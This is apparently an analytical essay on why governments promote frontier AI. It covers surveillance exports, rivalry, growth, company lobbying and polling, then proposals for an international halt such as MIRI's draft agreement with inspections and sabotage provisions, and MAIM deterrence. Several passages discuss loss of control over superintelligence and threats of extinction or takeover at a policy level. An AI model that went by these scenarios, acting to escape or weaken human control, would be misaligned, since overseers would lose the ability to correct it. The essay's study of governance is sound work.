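*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest seller, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were more likely to buy from China in years when they had political unrest. American exports showed no similar tilt towards repressive buyers. Still, mature democracies made an average of 18 deals each, against 8 or 9 for the other countries,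 probably in part because they are richer. Governments evidently want this technology for more than suppressing protests.

These studies are good evidence that an authoritarian government benefits from AI, but facial recognition is far from the frontier. After a halt, the police could keep using it and buy more of it. The same is probably true of the next step, software that predicts unrest, which doesn't require superintelligence. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a patent from the police in Fujian Province for software that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to predict "mass incidents". Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think political repression is the main source of Chinese innovation in AI.

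One of their smaller results is that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that a dictator who worries about his officers' loyalty might want more AI so that he can manage with fewer of them.

### Rivalry and the history of powerful technologies

Fear of a rival explains some American policies well. Transformer traces how three ideas spread among officials in the Biden administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT: that AI as capable as a person at most things would arrive soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate everyone else permanently. If all three are true, coming second is a disaster, and it makes sense to restrict China's access to chips.

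The historical evidence gives less reason to fear coming second. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined how three industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He found that the winner was usually the country that spread a broadly useful technology through its whole economy. In the popular theory, the winner is instead the country that invents the leading technology and monopolises the profits.

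Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. American colleges and workshops had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who put better machines into factories of every kind. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, partly because American businesses were better at adopting computers.

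Three revolutions are a small sample, and in each the change took decades. But if AI follows the same pattern, both countries could stop making it more capable and go on competing over how well they use it. RAND (2026), an American research organisation that often advises the government, divides the competition over AI into five races, including separate ones for frontier AI, military power and adoption in the economy. China's AI Plus programme looks more like an attempt to win the adoption race than a rush to build superintelligence.

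Officials who expect a sudden and permanent advantage will find this history unconvincing, and they may be right. A steam engine could not design a better steam engine, but if AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of several months might grow instead of shrinking. Ding's cases would then be a poor guide.

A race to lead in AI is a weaker explanation for why states with no hope of leading promote it. Saudi Arabia and North Korea aren't going to reach superintelligence before the United States. They may want AI because they have rivals closer to home, or because they fear depending on foreigners for something important, as Vladimir Putin says Russia does. But these fears mostly give a government reasons to own some AI, not the best model in the world. So a halt that applied to everyone might even suit countries that are behind, because nobody could pull further ahead of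 them.

### Growth

The promise of growth is a simpler explanation for why weaker states promote AI. A Gulf monarchy with cheap electricity can earn money from a data centre whichever country wins the AI race. In China, the Communist Party leadership named AI in 2024 as one of eight technologies critical to modernising the country, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

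AI is already contributing to economic growth in the United States. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of economic growth. Without that investment, he said, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

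That figure makes AI look more important than it was. The category includes ordinary computers and office software. American companies also import many of the chips, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If nobody had wanted to build AI data centres, some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone into other projects. Even so, a president who ordered a halt might cause a slump before the next election, and many voters would never see the danger that the halt protected them from. The slump would be milder if companies still needed many of the planned data centres to run their existing models.

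American chip policy shows that the motives of economic growth and rivalry with China can conflict. Export controls reduce American companies' sales, which a government interested only in growth would be reluctant to accept. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, by contrast, brought in money but gave China better hardware.

### Companies that ask for different things

AI companies and their investors have become much more active in politics. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying the federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

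The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the industry uses competition with China to protect itself. In the industry's argument, big companies are national champions, so breaking them up or restricting their use of personal data would help China, and giving them public money is a matter of national security. This argument suits the companies but could still be true, and many officials who have nothing to gain from it seem to believe it.

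September 2026 provided an unusually direct test of company influence, when Trump refused the slowdown that the heads of four leading AI companies wanted. If those companies controlled American policy, he should have agreed, or at least taken longer than a day to say no. (A cynic might reply that some of them expected a refusal and asked for the sake of appearances.)

But the laboratories are only part of the industry. Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up, and its chief executive opposed the slowdown. Cloud companies, data centre builders and shareholders in all these companies would also lose money from a slowdown. David Sacks, who helped write the administration's policy, had been a venture capitalist. So the refusal is strong evidence that the leading laboratories don't control policy, but rather weak evidence that investors don't influence it.

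Companies probably have the most influence on the details of regulation, which few voters follow. Even there, their influence is limited, as the Senate showed when it voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws.

### Believing in the power without believing in the danger

An official can think AI will soon be enormously powerful and still not worry about losing control of it. The three ideas Transformer describes are all about power, and together make an argument for going faster. Campaigners who persuade a government that superintelligence is close, but not that it is dangerous, may therefore make the race worse.

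Convincing evidence of danger has changed some policies. Anthropic's Mythos model made the Trump administration interested in an emergency channel with China, though not in limits on AI. But Mythos was frightening because it could be used as a weapon, and that kind of fear can also lead a government to want a better weapon.

Crisis exercises can help test whether governments race to build AI because they doubt its dangers. Organisers tell the players that something terrible has happened, so nobody can dismiss the danger as science fiction. If the players still race, disbelief can't be the whole explanation.

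RAND runs the largest series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Girven, who writes for the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time. In every scenario, including the one about a robot insurgency, the players act as the president's senior security officials and recommend what the US government should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario, "Two Moonshots", and explains that each exercise combines an acute threat to American security or prosperity with a sign that AI is about to transform the world.

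This design is useful for finding gaps in a government's plans, but it makes players unlikely to propose a halt. They have two hours to respond to an emergency, and their duty is to protect one country. An official who would support a treaty at a calmer time might reasonably think this was the wrong meeting to propose one.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of 15 to 20 officials played the cabinet of a country facing cyberattacks by criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the country's own government had promoted. Most countries are probably closer to this position than to a race for world domination.

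Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, is more relevant to motives because players make decisions about developing AI over a longer imagined period. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run over four years. It reports, among other patterns, that races made the simulated world less stable, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their countries. These findings suggest that knowing about a danger doesn't by itself stop people from competing. However, they are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and players expecting a game about a race may race more than real governments would.

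### What voters want

American policy runs against public opinion on the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow". Pew let people say they weren't sure and 16 percent did, so the small differences between the two polls don't mean much.

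The fears extend beyond jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

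Support for a ban depends on what the ban would cover. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI down, and very few want to stop it completely, because most expect it to bring medical discoveries and think the country needs it to compete. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The institute reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development.

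The two results are compatible. Someone can want to keep their chatbot, hope for new medicines and oppose superintelligence, and a halt that left existing systems in use would give them most of what they want. But "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with, and respondents weren't asked whether they would still support a halt if it caused a recession or let China build superintelligence first.

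The gap between voters and policy may reflect company influence, but a government might also ignore voters for other reasons. Leaders who fear China may think the public doesn't understand the stakes. They may also see little political risk. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

A third possibility is that officials share the opinions of the class they come from. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that people with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. If most senior officials resemble this group, some of the gap would exist even without corporate lobbying.

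### Questions that mention China

If fear of a rival drives opinion, support for speed should rise when a question mentions China. Polls have asked about AI speed and American leadership in several ways. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had 1,001 registered voters choose between care and speed in December 2025. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, asked 2,702 voters about giving up the American lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of that lead from 0 to 10, while Pew Research Center (2026) offered answers ranging from "extremely important" to "not at all important". An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question before and after discussing China.

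| Poll | What people had to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 chose care |
| Swartz | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
| RAND | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave it at least 6 |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
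| America's New Majority Project | Policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | Support rose from 19% to 33% after people considered China |

Most people seem to want both leadership and safety, and choose safety when they can't have both. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but weren't more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this to mean that many of them care more about the technology's opportunities than about beating China.

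The 14-point rise in the last poll suggests that talk of China increases support for speed, but two-thirds of respondents still didn't choose the fastest policy. The poll's design is also weak, because people who have just heard a series of questions about a threat can guess what the pollster wants.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes a randomised experiment that avoids some of these problems. All participants first read that analysts thought the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short articles, chosen at random. One urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead, one quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and one gave a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity.

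The article about staying ahead made little difference. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, but the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect, so the result may be partly due to Musk or to chance. The experiment also can't show what happens when nobody mentions China, because everyone first read about the arms race. People saw less conflict between racing and cooperating than the theory assumes, since their answers about investing in military AI were almost unrelated to their answers about cooperating with China.

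In the same survey, Americans put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on various AI problems at between 40 and 48 percent on average. This is encouraging, but the figure is old and the problems were much less demanding than a binding limit on frontier AI. America's New Majority Project later found that 74 percent of respondents didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI development. Such distrust is a reason to insist on inspections, but it may also stop politicians from starting to negotiate.

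### Opinion in China

Lundgren and Tallberg's study provides comparable figures for China. They showed people pairs of invented AI policies and asked which one they preferred. The policies varied at random in whether they stressed safety or innovation, put the government or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. The researchers compared thousands of choices to work out how much each feature mattered.

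Across the seven countries, people chose policies that stressed safety about 12 percentage points more often than those that stressed innovation. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese people also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Yet they were among the most likely to say that AI needed regulation, and they preferred government control to self-regulation by companies.

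The Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international rules. But another study of Americans, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that people who thought US dominance in AI very important still preferred to have multinational or public-private partnerships oversee advanced AI. American opinion apparently depends on the question asked.

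Chinese respondents may also have been careful about what they told a survey company, and their opinions put less pressure on a government that doesn't face free elections. The results are still evidence against the idea that the Chinese government is resisting strong public demand for a halt, but they don't suggest that people there would object if it agreed to one.

In the seven countries combined, people who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly, and whether they were on the political left or right made no difference. This fits the explanation that disbelief in the risks keeps policy permissive, though people who already wanted strict rules may have rated the risks higher to match that preference.

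### Which motives would survive in a world state?

The evidence suggests that governments promote frontier AI mainly because they are competing with rivals and think the danger is low, at least in the United States, where the president refused a slowdown that leading developers had asked for. The desire for economic growth better explains why so many countries want AI of some kind. The desire to control the population explains a lot about surveillance in China but little about attempts to build superintelligence. These are judgements, because no study has measured all five motives in one government.

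A world state would affect them differently, and so would a halt that let people keep using existing systems:

| Motive | In a world state | Would a halt with existing AI still in use satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Gone between states, though officials may still fear each other | Yes, if nobody cheats |
| Growth and tax revenue | Remains | Partly, because existing AI can still spread |
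| Control of the population | Remains, and perhaps grows | Mostly, unless the ruler wants to replace his officials |
| Influence of companies and investors | Depends on whether the ruler overrules them or profits from them | No, because many of them have invested in much better AI |
| Disbelief in catastrophe | Remains | No, because a halt would seem pointless |

Growth might matter less to a ruler without competitors, since nobody could compare his economy with a freer country's. But he would still have armies and officials to pay, and people who expected to get richer might blame him if they didn't.

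The desire for control is more likely to grow under a world dictator. A government with foreign enemies divides its attention between them and its own citizens, but he would have only his citizens and officials to fear.

Disbelief in the danger of AI could be hardest to correct under a world dictator, who wouldn't face elections and could ignore public opinion. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so elected politicians who dismiss the danger could eventually lose office over it.

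## Political proposals: can a halt be reached without a world state?

If voters or events changed the minds of leaders in Washington, those leaders would still need an arrangement that China could accept. The most detailed proposal for one is MIRI's draft agreement, which combines limits on chips and training runs with a set of institutions. These institutions show how much coercion a halt might need if every state keeps its own army.

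### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would run the agreement, set its policy and budget, and act only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, organise inspections and keep the technical rules up to date. In an emergency, its Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join, attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions.

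Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from arms control. The short-notice inspections, for example, come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the council called for an inspection, the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and foreign officials could meanwhile watch the site and search anyone leaving it. That is quick enough to catch a big data centre, since 10,000 H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a day.

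Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. If American intelligence suspected 200 sites in China and couldn't tell which one was in violation, 20 inspections would have a 10 percent chance of including it. So the inspections could confirm a good tip but would be unlikely to find the violation without one.

A bigger weakness is that the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block inspections of its own military bases. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would still have its satellites, spies and defectors, but nobody could overrule the refusal.

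### What happens to a cheat

Members would start with diplomacy, trade restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, or if there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". It could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips, or bomb the data centre. The attacker wouldn't need the council's permission, but it would have to explain itself publicly and say what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, a council member could presumably veto any finding against itself.

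Members would also promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. That promise is believable if the two superpowers have agreed to stop a small country. It is much harder to believe that China would not retaliate if American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre because American analysts thought it was training a forbidden model.

The amount of coercion therefore depends on who is on the receiving end:

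| Who | Under the MIRI draft | Under an authoritarian world state |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a home computer | Almost none | As much as the ruler wants |
| AI researcher | Interviews, checks on employment and national penalties, with asylum abroad for whistleblowers | The same or worse, with nowhere to go |
| AI company | Monitored chips and a ban on frontier training | The same, or seizure by the state |
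| Small country | Loses access to AI chips if it stays out, and risks sanctions or attack if it builds superintelligence | It no longer exists as an independent state |
| United States or China | Exposure, sanctions and the threat of sabotage, which it could answer in kind | Neither exists as an independent power |

For a small country, this is something like a world government led by two powers, with authority only over AI. The country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and it would remain a possible target after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even this might not be enough, because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite the sanctions that followed.

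If the United States withdrew from the agreement, nobody could make it hand over millions of chips. The draft mentions some ways to deal with this but doesn't adopt them. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or all new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. A kill switch would give each superpower a penalty stronger than the sanctions in the draft and less likely than an attack to start a war. It would also be a very attractive target for hackers.

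Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central control of chips and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, would have unrivalled power. That is a good reply to anyone who expects companies to keep superintelligence under control, but Scher and colleagues expect companies to fail. Their main reason for accepting the extra surveillance is therefore to avoid extinction, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has less reason to accept that surveillance.

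The consensus rule could also make the halt hard to end. The agreement would have no expiry date, and either superpower could veto raising the limits, even if most scientists thought it was safe to continue. The other superpower would then have to choose between waiting and leaving the agreement.

### Starting with small steps

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch a path to it, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Set against the public record in early December 2026, it looks like this:

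| Stage | What the United States and China would do | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | Agreed in 2024 to keep nuclear decisions with humans; no such promise about cyberattacks |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance | Agreed on an incident channel; no reports or announcements |
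| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of checking them | Nothing public |
| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force | Nothing |
| 5 and 6 | Solve the safety problems, then build superintelligence | Nothing |

The two governments have therefore done parts of the first two stages, though they were probably not following anyone's plan. This is mildly encouraging, but these are the easy stages, and a government can complete them without wanting to reach the fourth. Announcing training runs would be a more informative test, because each government would have to reveal something it currently prefers to hide.

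### Restraint through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that gets superintelligence first might dominate every other state, and that a state that loses control of it endangers them all. Because rivals can't tolerate either outcome, they argue, those rivals will sabotage any project that comes close, and if every state expects this, none will make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would destroy them in return.

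The sabotage would begin quietly, with a state spying on its rival's laboratories and then perhaps using an insider to spoil a training run. If that failed, the state could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and eventually with missiles. To keep the conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to see enough of each other's work to distinguish ordinary AI services from a bid for superintelligence.

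They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could check whether the other was complying. The inspections in the MIRI draft address the second objection, but the draft does less to address the first.

Most critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear explosion is an unmistakable signal under MAD, whereas MAIM lacks such a clear red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* question whether governments can follow a rival's progress well enough to recognise the critical moment.

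Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a real bid for superintelligence in 5 percent of years, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. There would be a true alarm in 4.5 percent of years and a false one in 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no such bid, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

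Sabotage may also fail. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a copy of the weights stored elsewhere, and Carlsmith thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable, partly because it stops working if countries learn to defend their projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the arrangement in its current form doesn't meet standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

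Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the tension exists whether or not anyone likes the theory, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They also think governments can make the situation more stable and work out red lines. The first point is persuasive if leaders believe superintelligence is near. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, therefore begins its version of the argument with what China would expect an American superintelligence to do to it.

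The events of 2026 are some evidence that leaders don't believe this yet. American companies have said openly that their models increasingly help to build the next ones, and China hasn't publicly threatened to sabotage them. It might be doing so secretly, but a secret threat deters nobody. So either Chinese leaders don't see an emergency or MAIM isn't working as predicted.

Even if deterrence worked, it would stop only the last step towards superintelligence and let states race up to that point. It is more useful as part of an agreement than as a replacement for one. The MIRI draft depends on the same threat of sabotage to restrain its two leading members, and Scher and colleagues call deterrence core to the draft's effectiveness. An agreement would at least define for both sides what counts as a violation. A breach of "no training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP" is far easier to recognise than a breach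 of "no bids for dominance", and inspectors would reduce the number of false alarms.

### Would the large states cheat?

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech that favours open markets in digital technology, thinks no such agreement would work. It was responding to a June 2026 post in which Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. The group points out that every government and company would have to comply, although some don't want to pause. The leading states wouldn't trust each other or welcome foreign inspectors. Each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and the others couldn't force a large state to stop even if they caught it. The group says a pause that worked would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide.

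The claim about enforcement is mostly right, and it largely applies to the MIRI draft too. Nothing in the draft could compel China or the United States to comply if either country was willing to accept the consequences of refusing.

The claim about incentives is weaker because it assumes that winning the race is desirable. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50 percent risk of extinction, but the risk is only 10 percent if both countries go slowly. If extinction counts as 0 and a future the country dominates counts as 100, racing alone is worth 50. If the country values a shared future at *x*, going slowly is worth 0.9*x*, which is better when *x* is more than about 56. So a country whose leaders believed the 50 percent estimate would have to dislike sharing the future quite a lot for cheating to make sense. The Internet Governance Project doesn't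 believe it, since it rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. Many officials agree with the project, so they do have an incentive to cheat.

Carlsmith also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each government is sure the other will cheat, each has a reason to cheat first, and both will later think they were right.

He partly agrees with the sceptics about surveillance. He calls the apparatus needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI methods "extremely scary", though monitoring chips worries him less. He estimates that, at roughly the slow estimate of algorithmic progress, a cheat with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. A ban would probably slow this down. He guesses that a large coalition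 could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and perhaps for a fair while longer, but that a pause of several decades might be impossible.

He still thinks a delay of a few years would be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first years of extra safety research to achieve that reduction easily.

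Restarting AI development might be harder than stopping it. Inside one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and decide whether its next model is safe, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft they don't build. An international regulator would need Chinese staff as well as American ones, and the American government would assume that anything they saw would reach the Chinese government. Those secrets would also help any hidden projects catch up. Carlsmith doesn't have a solution. An agreement that only stopped development would avoid the problem until somebody wanted to start again, which makes it simpler but also more likely to become permanent or collapse.

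The Internet Governance Project once tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body should do, but governments wouldn't commit to one. This suggests that better verification technology may not be enough to produce a treaty. The parallel isn't close, because governments that hack others gain nothing from a body that exposes hackers, while those that fear superintelligence gain a great deal from stopping their rivals. Still, people who have played out similar AI agreements in war games report that the agreements often break down.

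### What waiting costs

MIRI answers the objection that a halt is politically unrealistic by noting that states often lack the will to do something until, suddenly, they have it. An alarming accident, a popular movement or a better understanding among officials could change their minds. But if they change their minds too late, their willingness may be of little use. Barnett lists several political reasons for this, in addition to the technical ones.

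One obstacle is dependence on AI. The more hospitals, armies and offices rely on AI, the more disruptive a halt appears, and people who are fond of an AI companion may vote to protect it. A halt that leaves existing systems running would avoid much of this, but investors would still lose money on data centres built in expectation of better models. Barnett considers dependence difficult to reverse.

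He is more hopeful about the influence of AI companies, which he classifies as reversible. But they are getting richer and could use their own models to persuade the public. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

The international situation could also get worse. For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, and each could get its allies to join. If AI spreads to more countries, or more countries stop following either superpower, many more governments will have to agree. A war between the two would probably rule out an agreement for years and give both a stronger reason to race.

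Great powers may also refuse inspections. Barnett thinks they could change their minds, and points to the START nuclear treaties, under which Americans and Soviets inspected each other's weapons sites despite deep distrust. The first treaty took nine years of intermittent talks. In that time, even at the slow estimate, algorithmic progress would reduce a training run that needs 100,000 chips to one that needs about five. AI negotiations would have to be faster than that unless a temporary halt were already in place.

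### Does refusal now mean refusal later?

Governments have refused to slow down, and many people conclude that there is no political solution. For that to follow, at least three other things have to be true:

1. The reasons for refusing will last.
2. If they don't last, they will change only after a halt has become technically impossible.
3. Nothing that governments might accept sooner would help enough.

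The historical record is fairly strong evidence against the first of these. American and Soviet negotiators argued for years over how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. Less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they signed a treaty banning every kind of test except underground ones, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983, but in December 1987 he signed a treaty with it, which lasted until 2019, that abolished a whole class of missiles and stationed inspectors from each country outside the other's factories.

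Governments have also accepted enormous economic costs at short notice. By early April 2020 they had told about half of humanity to stay at home because of Covid-19, which almost nobody would have predicted in January. The Chinese government kept an exceptionally strict version of this policy for almost three years, then dropped most of it within weeks of street protests in late 2022. So even an authoritarian government that has staked its reputation on a policy can abandon it quickly.

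In a smaller example from AI itself, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everybody, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Three months later, the same administration rejected a general slowdown. It evidently objects to slowing the industry but is willing to stop a particular model when it sees a specific danger.

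These cases were easier than AI in important ways. A virus gives nobody an advantage, so governments had little reason to want more of it. The test ban let both superpowers keep their bombs and improve them through underground tests. People could also see the danger before it was too late to act. With AI, the first unmistakable evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself, or a model so good at hacking that generals want it more than they fear it. The accidents in the summer of 2026 alarmed some executives enough to change their minds, but the two governments agreed only to a hotline and some talks.

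In the Australian article, Muhammad Amir expects a pause to fail because states are rivals and software is hard to inspect. He also points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced phone chips for Huawei within a year of the United States restricting chip exports. This shows how determined a government can be when a rival alone imposes the limits, but it is weaker evidence about limits that both have accepted. Making phone chips is also much less demanding than equipping a frontier data centre.

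The second premise depends on timing, which nobody knows. Suppose a decisive change of political will comes on average once in ten years, and the technical opportunity for a halt closes on average after five. If the two events are independent and the likelihood of each stays constant over time, the chance that the change of will comes first is (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/5), or one in three. If governments tracked chips better and this kept the opportunity open for ten years on average, the chance would rise to one in two. These numbers are made up, but they show how a government that doesn't intend to halt AI could still make a later halt more likely. Most of Barnett's recommendations are measures of this kind, such as recording where chips go and keeping chip factories in a few countries.

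On the third premise, Amir himself thinks governments could agree on some restraints that benefit each of them whatever the others do, such as human control over lethal weapons. These would make accidental war less likely, but they wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. A domestic law could do more. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could restrain its own companies, and whichever country is ahead could use its lead to work on safety. That would give the United States only about half a year, but Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by both countries with no enforcement elsewhere would last a couple of years. The longer period might be enough if making AI safe takes two years of hard work, but neither would be nearly enough if it takes decades.

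So present refusal does not rule out a later halt, though it is reasonable to think that one is unlikely soon. The test ban also suggests that early work on verification could improve the odds. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, but officials had already spent about five years arguing over what each side could detect and what it would have to inspect. American and Chinese officials have not publicly begun that kind of work on limits to AI.
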